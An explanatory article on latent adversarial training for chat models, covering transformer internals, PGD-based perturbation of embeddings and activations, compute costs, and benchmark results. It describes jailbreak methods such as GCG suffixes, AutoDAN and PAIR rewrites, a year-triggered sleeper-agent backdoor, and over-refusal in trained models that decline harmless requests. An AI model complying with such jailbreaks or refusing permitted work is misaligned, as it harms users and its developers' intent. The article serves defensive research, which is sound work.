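# Latent adversarial training for language models: how it works, what data it needs and what it costs in usefulness

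## Adversarial training and the parts of a language model it can act on

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving as its developers want while an optimisation procedure disturbs its internal computation. Researchers have used it mainly on chat models, to make them refuse harmful requests more reliably, to remove hidden behaviour that someone has planted in them, and to erase specified knowledge. LAT is based on adversarial training, which developed in image recognition. In that setting, a developer searches for the small change to a picture that most damages the network's answer, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. LAT follows the same procedure but, instead of the input, it changes the network's hidden activations (or latents), the vectors of numbers that the model computes between its input and its output.

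Nearly all the published evidence on chat models comes from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results hold for much larger models.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. Its tokeniser first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", with the markers a chat format puts around it, might come to 20 tokens, so the model starts with 20 vectors.

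These vectors are the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. The description goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each of them adds to the stream twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the passage of the vector at position i through layer l as two sums:

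$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The attention block (Attn) takes in the vectors at position i and all earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the vector at position i. This is how the vector at "knife" comes to depend on "sharpen". The feed-forward block (FFN) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After layer 32, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each of the 128,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model uses the last position because attention only reaches backwards and, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, no other position has access to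 the whole prompt. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Since the blocks only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 8 stays in the sum through to the output and changes what every later block computes. With 20 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, there are 81,920 numbers to adjust after each layer. Each can change by an arbitrarily small amount, whereas a token can only be replaced with a different token.

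### What fine-tuning changes and what it may leave in place

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on a very large body of text, including knowledge that developers don't want it to share. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In refusal training, that dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals, and developers often add a second loss term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Jailbreaks are prompts that get the model to give the harmful answer anyway. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) lists persuasive text, personas, low-resource languages, encoded requests and unintelligible strings of characters among the known kinds.

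A backdoor, or trojan, is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone usually plants it by poisoning the training data. For example, Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent" model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A developer who does not know the trigger has no example of the failure to train on.

Unlearning means fine-tuning a model to remove specified knowledge. The early motive was privacy and copyright, but Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that researchers increasingly want to use it to remove dangerous capabilities.

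Ordinary fine-tuning acts on a model's outputs and shapes its internal representations only indirectly. A model can reach a low loss on harmful requests by refusing whenever a request looks like the training examples, while keeping the ability to answer. Jain and colleagues, whom both LAT papers cite, compared fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. In support of this view, Casper and colleagues cite evidence that dormant capabilities return easily after pruning some of the weights or fine-tuning on a handful of examples. This is good evidence that the capabilities survived in those models, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning can never remove one, so it is safer to say that fine-tuning may suppress capabilities.

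To find out whether training of this kind has worked, and what it has cost in ordinary usefulness, researchers rely on a small stock of public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects |
| GSM8K | Accuracy on grade-school maths word problems that take several steps |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers to open-ended questions, normally over two turns, with a language model as judge |
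| HarmBench | How often attacks get a model to fulfil a standard set of harmful requests, with a classifier as judge |
| StrongREJECT | How fully a response fulfils a forbidden request; its automatic grader aims to avoid counting failed attacks as successes |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, on harmless prompts that share wording with harmful ones (how to "kill" a computer process, for instance) |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal on a much larger set of machine-written prompts that look harmful and are not |

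### A search inside a training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone has used since:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with correct answer y, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The adversary adds the perturbation δ, chosen from a set S that usually contains all vectors no longer than some bound ε. The inner step holds the weights fixed and finds the δ that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer step then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to lower that loss, on average over the data D. Researchers usually call the inner search the "adversary", though the developer runs both steps.

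The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a zero or random δ, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a step that way, and shrinks δ back to the bound if the step took it outside. For example, if ε = 1 and a step leaves δ with a length of 1.25, PGD multiplies δ by 0.8. After several such steps, the developer updates the weights once, on the perturbed example. K steps of PGD need K forward and backward passes through the network, whereas ordinary training needs one per weight update.

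PGD might not find anything close to the worst case, because the loss in a deep network has many separate peaks as a function of δ, and gradient steps could easily end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in clearly different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks stayed above 89% accuracy on MNIST handwritten digits but reached only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also found that robust networks had to be considerably larger than networks that only needed to handle clean images.

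A low inner maximum means that no perturbation in S does much damage, which is a guarantee of sorts, but only within S. For photographs, "every pixel may change by an imperceptible amount" is a sensible definition of S. Nobody has an equally natural definition for jailbreaks, because a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a stage play is not a small change to the plain request in any obvious sense. So for language models, the usefulness of the guarantee depends heavily on where δ enters and how large it may be.

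Casper and colleagues split the model at some layer into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. Adversarial training on inputs uses the loss L(g(f(x + δ)), y), where δ is the attack's perturbation. LAT only moves δ from the input to the activations, which makes the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

### From image classifiers to chat models

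The first researchers to train networks this way at scale mostly wanted better accuracy on clean data. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017), Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues perturbed the intermediate layers of image classifiers to prevent overfitting. To save computing time, they skipped the inner search and reused the gradients from the previous batch of images as perturbations for the current one. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, rose from 56.1% to 59.2%.

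Improved robustness was a by-product, and the results were mixed. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, a network trained without perturbations scored 89.4% on clean images and 34.7% under the strongest attack tested. Training on perturbed inputs gave 88.7% and 77.1%, while training on perturbed layers gave 91.2% and 68.4%. Under the weakest attack, the layerwise version scored slightly higher than the input version, so which method was more robust depended on the strength of the attack.

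Text was a harder case because a word can't be changed by a small amount. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed the word embeddings of a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. They said they did not intend this as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. The better of their two variants reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Every adversarial variant also beat every control that used random noise instead. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the direction that raises the loss, so it has little effect on the loss.

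Embedding perturbations then became a common way to improve the accuracy of BERT and its relatives, transformers with a few hundred million parameters that researchers fine-tuned for one task at a time. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The paper contrasted this with vision, where adversarial training had reduced accuracy on unperturbed images by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

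*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) combined two penalties. The first applies to any change in the model's output when the embeddings move slightly, and the second applies when an update moves the model too far from its own previous outputs. BERT gained about one point on a large inference task (MNLI) and almost eight on a small one (RTE). The second penalty is a forerunner of the KL penalty in LAT, which penalizes a model for departing from the output probabilities it had before that training began.

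The gains did not extend to every task. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested plain embedding-space adversarial training on a wider range of tasks. BERT improved by 0.9 and 1.2 points on two sentence-classification tasks but lost 3.4 points on HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning. The researchers attributed this to perturbations that, on the harder tasks, fooled the small classifier on top of BERT but barely changed the representations underneath. When they modified the attack to also push those representations away from their normal values, BERT scored 1.1 points higher on HellaSWAG than it did without adversarial training. These results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They are still an early sign that adversarial training can make language models worse at reasoning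 tasks, and that the size of the loss depends on what the attack targets.

Casper and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of models with up to 7 billion parameters for a new purpose, defending against failures that the developer has not found yet. In their scenario, real attackers cannot change the activations. They hypothesized that many different failures, including jailbreaks and backdoors, involve a smaller number of internal states, and that an adversary acting directly on those states can trigger the failures without knowing the inputs that cause them. Some of the states the adversary reaches cannot be produced by any input.

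The benefit of latent adversarial training (LAT) varied a great deal by task, as measured by the area under the curve that plots robustness against clean performance. For image classification, LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-space training did, on kinds of attack not used in training. For a text classifier, its advantage over embedding-space training was about 1%.

The adversary in those experiments was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the desired output in whatever direction raised the loss most. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary, which looks for the perturbation that makes a specified bad output most likely, such as a compliant answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. Training then teaches the model to refuse under that perturbation. This requires examples of both the unwanted and the wanted behaviour for each prompt, so it loses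 some of the generality that Casper and colleagues wanted. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to existing methods for refusal, backdoor removal and unlearning. Xhonneux and colleagues were working on targeted perturbations of the embeddings at the same time, and the version of LAT that did best against jailbreaks on average had one adversary at the embeddings and others at four layers of the residual stream.

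## Choosing what to perturb: tokens, embeddings or hidden activations

The adversary in adversarial training can perturb the prompt text, the token embeddings, or the hidden activations. Perturbing the text best matches real jailbreaks, since people who attack a deployed model normally control only the text, but searching over text takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Searching over text and searching over vectors

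If an adversary can append 20 tokens to a harmful request and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, there are 32,000^20 possible suffixes, or about 10^90. Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. Gradient descent can't choose the tokens directly either, because tokenisation is not differentiable, as Casper and colleagues note: tokens don't change by small amounts.

Greedy token search partly gets around this. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and uses gradients to estimate which single-token swaps look promising. These estimates are rough because a swap moves the embedding too far for the local slope to predict the loss well, so the search runs the model on several hundred of the swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers use both to attack finished models and to generate attacks during training.

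With vectors, none of this checking is necessary. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a separate perturbation to each token's embedding and improve it with PGD, in steps of the form

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta_t)\big)$$

Here ŷ is the harmful answer the attack targets, f gives the model's probability of producing that answer, and α is the step size. A single backward pass gives the direction in which to change each number in δ, so the attack can update them all at once. The same procedure works on hidden activations.

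### The difference in compute

R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), introduced with HarmBench, is the main example of training on token attacks. It takes five GCG steps for each adversarial example, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes. The two algorithms from Xhonneux and colleagues use ten forward and ten backward passes. They count 166 million passes for a whole R2D2 run, compared with 234,000 and 553,000 for their own algorithms. On one A100 GPU, a single weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with theirs, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

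Sheshadri and colleagues counted compute the same way for Llama 2 7B. R2D2 used 6,558 times as much as plain refusal training, while embedding-space adversarial training used 9 times as much, with or without LAT. Adding adversaries in the residual stream did not increase this count, since one backward pass yields the gradients at every layer.

R2D2 therefore needs more than 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The ratios probably differ because a GPU can process many candidate suffixes in one batch, which saves time without reducing the number of passes. The GPU-hour ratio is more useful for planning a training run. The R2D2 runs also needed eight GPUs, while every other run fitted on one.

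LAT still takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They ran the PGD search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and trained a small add-on applied to the activations instead of the weights. This cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness. They tested it only on language models used as classifiers, so the saving might not carry over to chat models.

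Xhonneux and colleagues cut the inner search from ten steps to one. On Gemma 2B, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points with one step and by 52.5 with ten. The difference is only four test prompts, so the two versions were about equally robust. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points with one step and by 1.4 with ten.

### States that no prompt can produce

Perturbing embeddings or hidden activations takes less computation than searching for adversarial text, but that isn't a reason to choose hidden activations over embeddings. The argument for hidden activations is that the adversary can find failures it would miss if it could only change the input. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only if it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An adversary restricted to inputs would have to solve the problem first, while one with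 access to the activations only has to find the internal change that the solution would cause.

Jermyn also saw that this makes the adversary's task too easy. If the aim is to stop a model from ever writing the word "kill", an adversary at the last layer can always push the activations toward that word, and training against it teaches the model nothing useful. He proposed keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, limiting the size of its changes, and letting it alter only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, had similarly argued that "pseudo-inputs", which stand in for real inputs in the adversary's search, must be restricted because otherwise the model has no chance of behaving well on all of them.

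A limit on how much each activation changes can also make the adversary's task too hard. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the switch might be one activation that is very large when the solution is present and small otherwise. Under such a limit, the adversary would have to find a combination of small changes upstream that sets the switch off, which could be as hard as solving the original problem. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones. The L2 bound in later LAT work, which limits the ordinary length of δ, allows both.

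A latent adversary can produce activations that no prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the mapping from one layer to the next, which is usually not surjective (it does not cover every possible vector). They see this as an advantage because the larger search space might make up for the prompts that developers fail to find.

Activation steering, a related technique, adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at every token position to change a model's behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches none of the activations that prompts produce. Prompts can produce only countably many activations, whereas the space of vectors is continuous. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and weights that were randomly initialised and trained for a finite number of steps.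 Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to match at the next.

The theorem alone is limited evidence because it concerns exact equality. Two activations that differ in the tenth decimal place count as different even if the model behaves identically. The experiments are more informative. On three open-weight models, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations and found none that came close. Prompts assembled from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered behaviour, and prefixes full of worked examples left the activations far from the steered ones. Unlike a steering vector, LAT perturbs each token separately, which gives the adversary more freedom, so its perturbations probably leave the set of activations that prompts can produce at least as easily.

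LAT can train a model against failures for which nobody has found a prompt, but it can also train it against failures that no prompt could cause, and it is hard to tell which is happening. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by clipping the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed values in the batch. This is a crude filter, because each value can be within that range even if the combination never occurs.

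Since the attackers in their threat model cannot change the activations, resistance to latent perturbations is not a goal in itself, and breaking a LAT model by steering its activations doesn't show that the training failed at its purpose. Mishra and colleagues likewise warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. However, this argument holds only if the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone who downloads an open model can perturb its activations without limit, and when Xhonneux and colleagues ran unbounded embedding attacks on their trained models, the attacks succeeded against all of them.

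Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, and suggest that training on them could support stronger assurances of robustness. This would follow if the perturbations covered every state that a jailbreak can produce, but a bounded δ on the tokens of the plain request does not. A jailbreak usually adds text, which creates token positions that δ doesn't perturb, and it may move the activations of the original tokens much further than the bound ε. Whether robustness to latent attacks carries over to jailbreaks therefore needs testing.

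Casper and colleagues tried perturbing the residual stream and also the queries, keys and values, which are the intermediate vectors inside the attention block. They consistently got the best results from the residual stream. When they trained Llama 2 7B to forget undesirable text, perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the embeddings on one dataset and about equally well on another.

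### From embedding perturbations to token attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested this carry-over for embedding perturbations, using two training algorithms. CAT, which they expand as "Continuous-Adversarial UL" (UL stands for "unlikelihood"), has three loss terms. On harmful prompts perturbed by the adversary, one term raises the probability of a fixed refusal and another lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset, to preserve utility.

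CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) needs no such utility data. For a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, it computes

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The model reaches it when the refusal has become e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was in the original model on the unperturbed prompt. Going beyond the target increases the loss again, which helps to keep the model from drifting into refusing everything.

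The researchers trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with text. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The last three columns of the table below are attack success rates on 40 HarmBench prompts. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages.

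| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | None | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
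| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| | CAPO | 54.1 | 5.3 | 64 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | 42.5 | ≤10 | ≤10 |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

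A few of these numbers are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 60% in the results table but 40% in the text. The Zephyr row for CAT is labelled CAPO in the same table, although it is called CAT in the text.

Training on embedding perturbations clearly reduced the success of GCG, a token attack not used in training. The perturbations caused this reduction. Fine-tuning on the same data with CAPO's loss but without perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points (one prompt out of 40) on Gemma and raised it by the same amount on Phi-3-Mini.

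Robustness carried over much less reliably to PAIR. CAT made no difference against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral. This may be because a thorough rewrite is further from a small perturbation of the original prompt than a suffix is. CAPO did far better on both models, but Mistral then answered only about 64% of harmless requests. Zephyr, also trained with CAPO, answered 72.5%. Some later methods mix token attacks back into training to better balance robustness and usefulness.

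Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, across Gemma models trained with different bounds. They conclude that continuous attacks can be a reliable proxy for discrete ones. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation that strong across four data points. Four versions of one 2-billion-parameter model are weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace text attacks when testing a model.

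Utility is harder to judge. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the markers that format the input as a conversation, so a model can score well while refusing most requests in chat. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore kept the template and wrote 40 harmless requests in HarmBench's imperative style, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model refused more than half of them, though it would tell a story if the request began with "Could you please". Polite phrasing also got it to explain how to build a bomb. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, so CAT had a milder version of the same problem. Other researchers have since re-tested these models on a wider range of benign tasks.

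### A theory of the carry-over

The experiments don't show why perturbing embeddings should help against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a proof for a much simpler model that learns in context, meaning it picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each prompt lists N example pairs with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w changes from prompt to prompt, followed by a query x whose y the model has to predict. The model has an embedding matrix that maps each xᵢ to a vector with d components, followed by a single attention layer without the softmax.

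During training, the adversary may add a vector of length up to ε to the embedding of every example. At test time, a different adversary changes the raw inputs xᵢ of the last M examples by up to ρ each, which is meant to correspond to a suffix attack. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error R under the test attack satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

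The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, roughly the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. If σ_min is 1 and the singular values stay fixed, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17. So training against perturbed embeddings gives a guarantee against perturbed inputs.

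The proof assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, that the weights start from a particular symmetric arrangement, and that training minimises a simpler loss that is always at least as large as the real one. It also assumes that the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. This last condition is easy to meet if each token is treated as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, since an embedding of 4,096 numbers is far smaller than an input of 32,000.

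A bigger problem is that the test adversary in the theorem can move each input by any small amount. The proof connects two continuous spaces, so it applies to discrete tokens only by analogy. The proof also covers only perturbations of the embeddings, so it doesn't explain why perturbing layer 8 or 16 would help.

The bound can also fall because the model responds less to its examples. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so if the embedding matrix stays the same, the prediction shrinks toward zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero ignores its examples, so they can't mislead it. The nearest equivalent in a chat model would be one that refuses everything, so the theorem is compatible with a large loss of usefulness.

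Fu and Wang use the bound to propose a change to CAT. Very large singular values raise the numerator and a very small one lowers the denominator, so they add a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, with weight β. They call the result ER-CAT (embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training). They measured utility as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length:

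| Model | Win rate before training (%) | Win rate, CAT (%) | Win rate, ER-CAT (%) | GCG success, CAT (%) | GCG success, ER-CAT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
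| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and utility. Vicuna and Mistral recovered a good deal of utility, but PAIR's success rate against Vicuna rose from 7.8% to 16%. Llama 2 and Qwen became somewhat more robust to GCG and lost a little utility. Llama 3.1 lost another 16 points of win rate with almost no gain in robustness to GCG, and the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9%.

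It is also unclear how much of this came from the new penalty, because the CAT runs gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 and the ER-CAT runs only 0.1. A lower safety weight alone would be expected to raise utility and let more attacks through, which is the pattern in Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang found no clear trend in utility or robustness when they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen. They suspect that the optimiser rescales the gradients and so cancels the effect of β. Possibly the penalty just does very little. A run with the lower safety weight and no penalty would help to decide between these explanations.

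## Running the training loop

Targeted LAT against jailbreaks needs two datasets. In Sheshadri and colleagues' setup, each entry in the first dataset has a harmful prompt x, a harmless completion c (a refusal) and a harmful completion r (a compliant answer). The second dataset has ordinary prompts with helpful answers. Training uses batches from both, but the adversary perturbs only the harmful prompts.

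### One batch, step by step

The model runs on the harmful prompt, and at each chosen layer the training program adds δ to the residual stream at every position of the prompt. Let P_θ(r | x, δ) be the probability that the model with weights θ gives the harmful completion under this perturbation. PGD looks for the δ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

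The first term gets smaller as the harmful completion becomes more likely, and the second gets smaller as the refusal becomes less likely. In each iteration, the program evaluates both completions under the same δ, then updates δ at all the chosen layers. If the perturbation at any layer exceeds its bound, the program projects it back to that bound.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt because the attack trains toward a harmful answer and the defence toward a refusal. The two completions have different tokens, so a vector fitted to the 25th token of one would not suit the 25th token of the other. Perturbing the prompt can still affect the whole answer, since every later token attends to the prompt. The perturbation acts most directly at the last prompt position, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. At earlier positions, a δ added at layer 30 of a 32-layer model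 can reach the answer only through attention in the remaining layer or two.

When PGD has finished, the program keeps δ as it is and updates the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The model's training loss is the attack loss with the two completions swapped. Its "toward" term raises the probability of the refusal, and its "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

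For a harmful token with probability p, the away term −log(1 − p) is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit is proportional to p, so the term has little effect on the model once the token is unlikely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), which trained LAT models as a comparison for its own defence, instead writes the objective as the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one. This difference has no lower limit, because the loss on the harmful completion can grow indefinitely. Training with this formula as written could keep changing the weights just to make very unlikely tokens even less likely.

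The notation can also mislead because it treats a completion as a single event. If a harmful answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The away term would then also be about 0.00003, which is too small to teach the model anything. If the term is applied to each token instead, it is 2.30 per token. Sheshadri and colleagues write their unlearning loss as a sum over tokens, and the jailbreak loss presumably works the same way.

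The last part of the step uses the ordinary prompts, without δ. There are two versions of the benign loss. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the dataset's answer y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second is the KL penalty, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training, with weights θ*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, KL}} = \text{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\;\|\;P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

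Lowering one of the two losses can raise the other. Suppose the original model begins its answer to "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" with "Use" 70% of the time and "Hold" 30% of the time, and the answer in the dataset begins with "Hold". If training shifts the model to 50% each, the SFT loss on that token falls from 1.20 to 0.69, while the KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.08. SFT therefore moves the model toward the dataset's style even where the original answer was fine. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty preserves more than SFT when the benign data is poor relative to the model. They used SFT for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3. A later section covers the evidence on which is better.

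The complete loss for the weights is the sum of the defence loss and one of the benign losses. The two don't need to be applied in the same update, and the Llama 2 runs, for example, alternated between adversarial batches and ordinary fine-tuning batches.

### The attack on two numbers

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an activation that has two numbers instead of 4,096. Let h = (1.0, 0.5), and suppose the rest of the model only takes the dot product of h with a refusal read-out w = (2, −1). The logit is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns this into P(refuse) = 0.82, and the loss, −log P(refuse), is 0.20.

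The logit falls fastest when δ points in the opposite direction to w. Since w has length √5 ≈ 2.24, the worst δ with ε = 0.5 is

$$\delta = -0.5 \times \frac{(2,\,-1)}{2.24} = (-0.447,\; 0.224)$$

This moves the activation to (0.553, 0.724). The logit falls to 0.38 and P(refuse) to 0.59, while the loss rises to 0.52.

PGD has to search for the answer, and here it finds it in two iterations. With a step size of 1, the first step gives δ = (−0.365, 0.182), which has length 0.41 and is within the bound. The second step is larger because the model is now less likely to refuse, and it takes δ to (−1.079, 0.539), with length 1.21. The projection multiplies this by 0.41, which gives (−0.447, 0.224) again. PGD usually needs more iterations on a real model because the best direction changes as δ changes, whereas in this example it always lies along w.

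Now the weights change while δ stays the same. One update on the refusal loss with a learning rate of 0.5 turns w into (2.112, −0.853). P(refuse) rises from 0.59 to 0.63 under the perturbation and from 0.82 to 0.84 without it. δ is now slightly out of date, since it gives the new model a logit of 0.550 and a new search would lower that to 0.547. The gap is small because the weights barely moved, so a program can reasonably make several updates before it searches for a new δ.

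### Settings that have worked

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. For the jailbreak experiments, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own perturbation bound. They chose the bound, ε, with a sweep in every experiment. Each training run took less than 12 hours.

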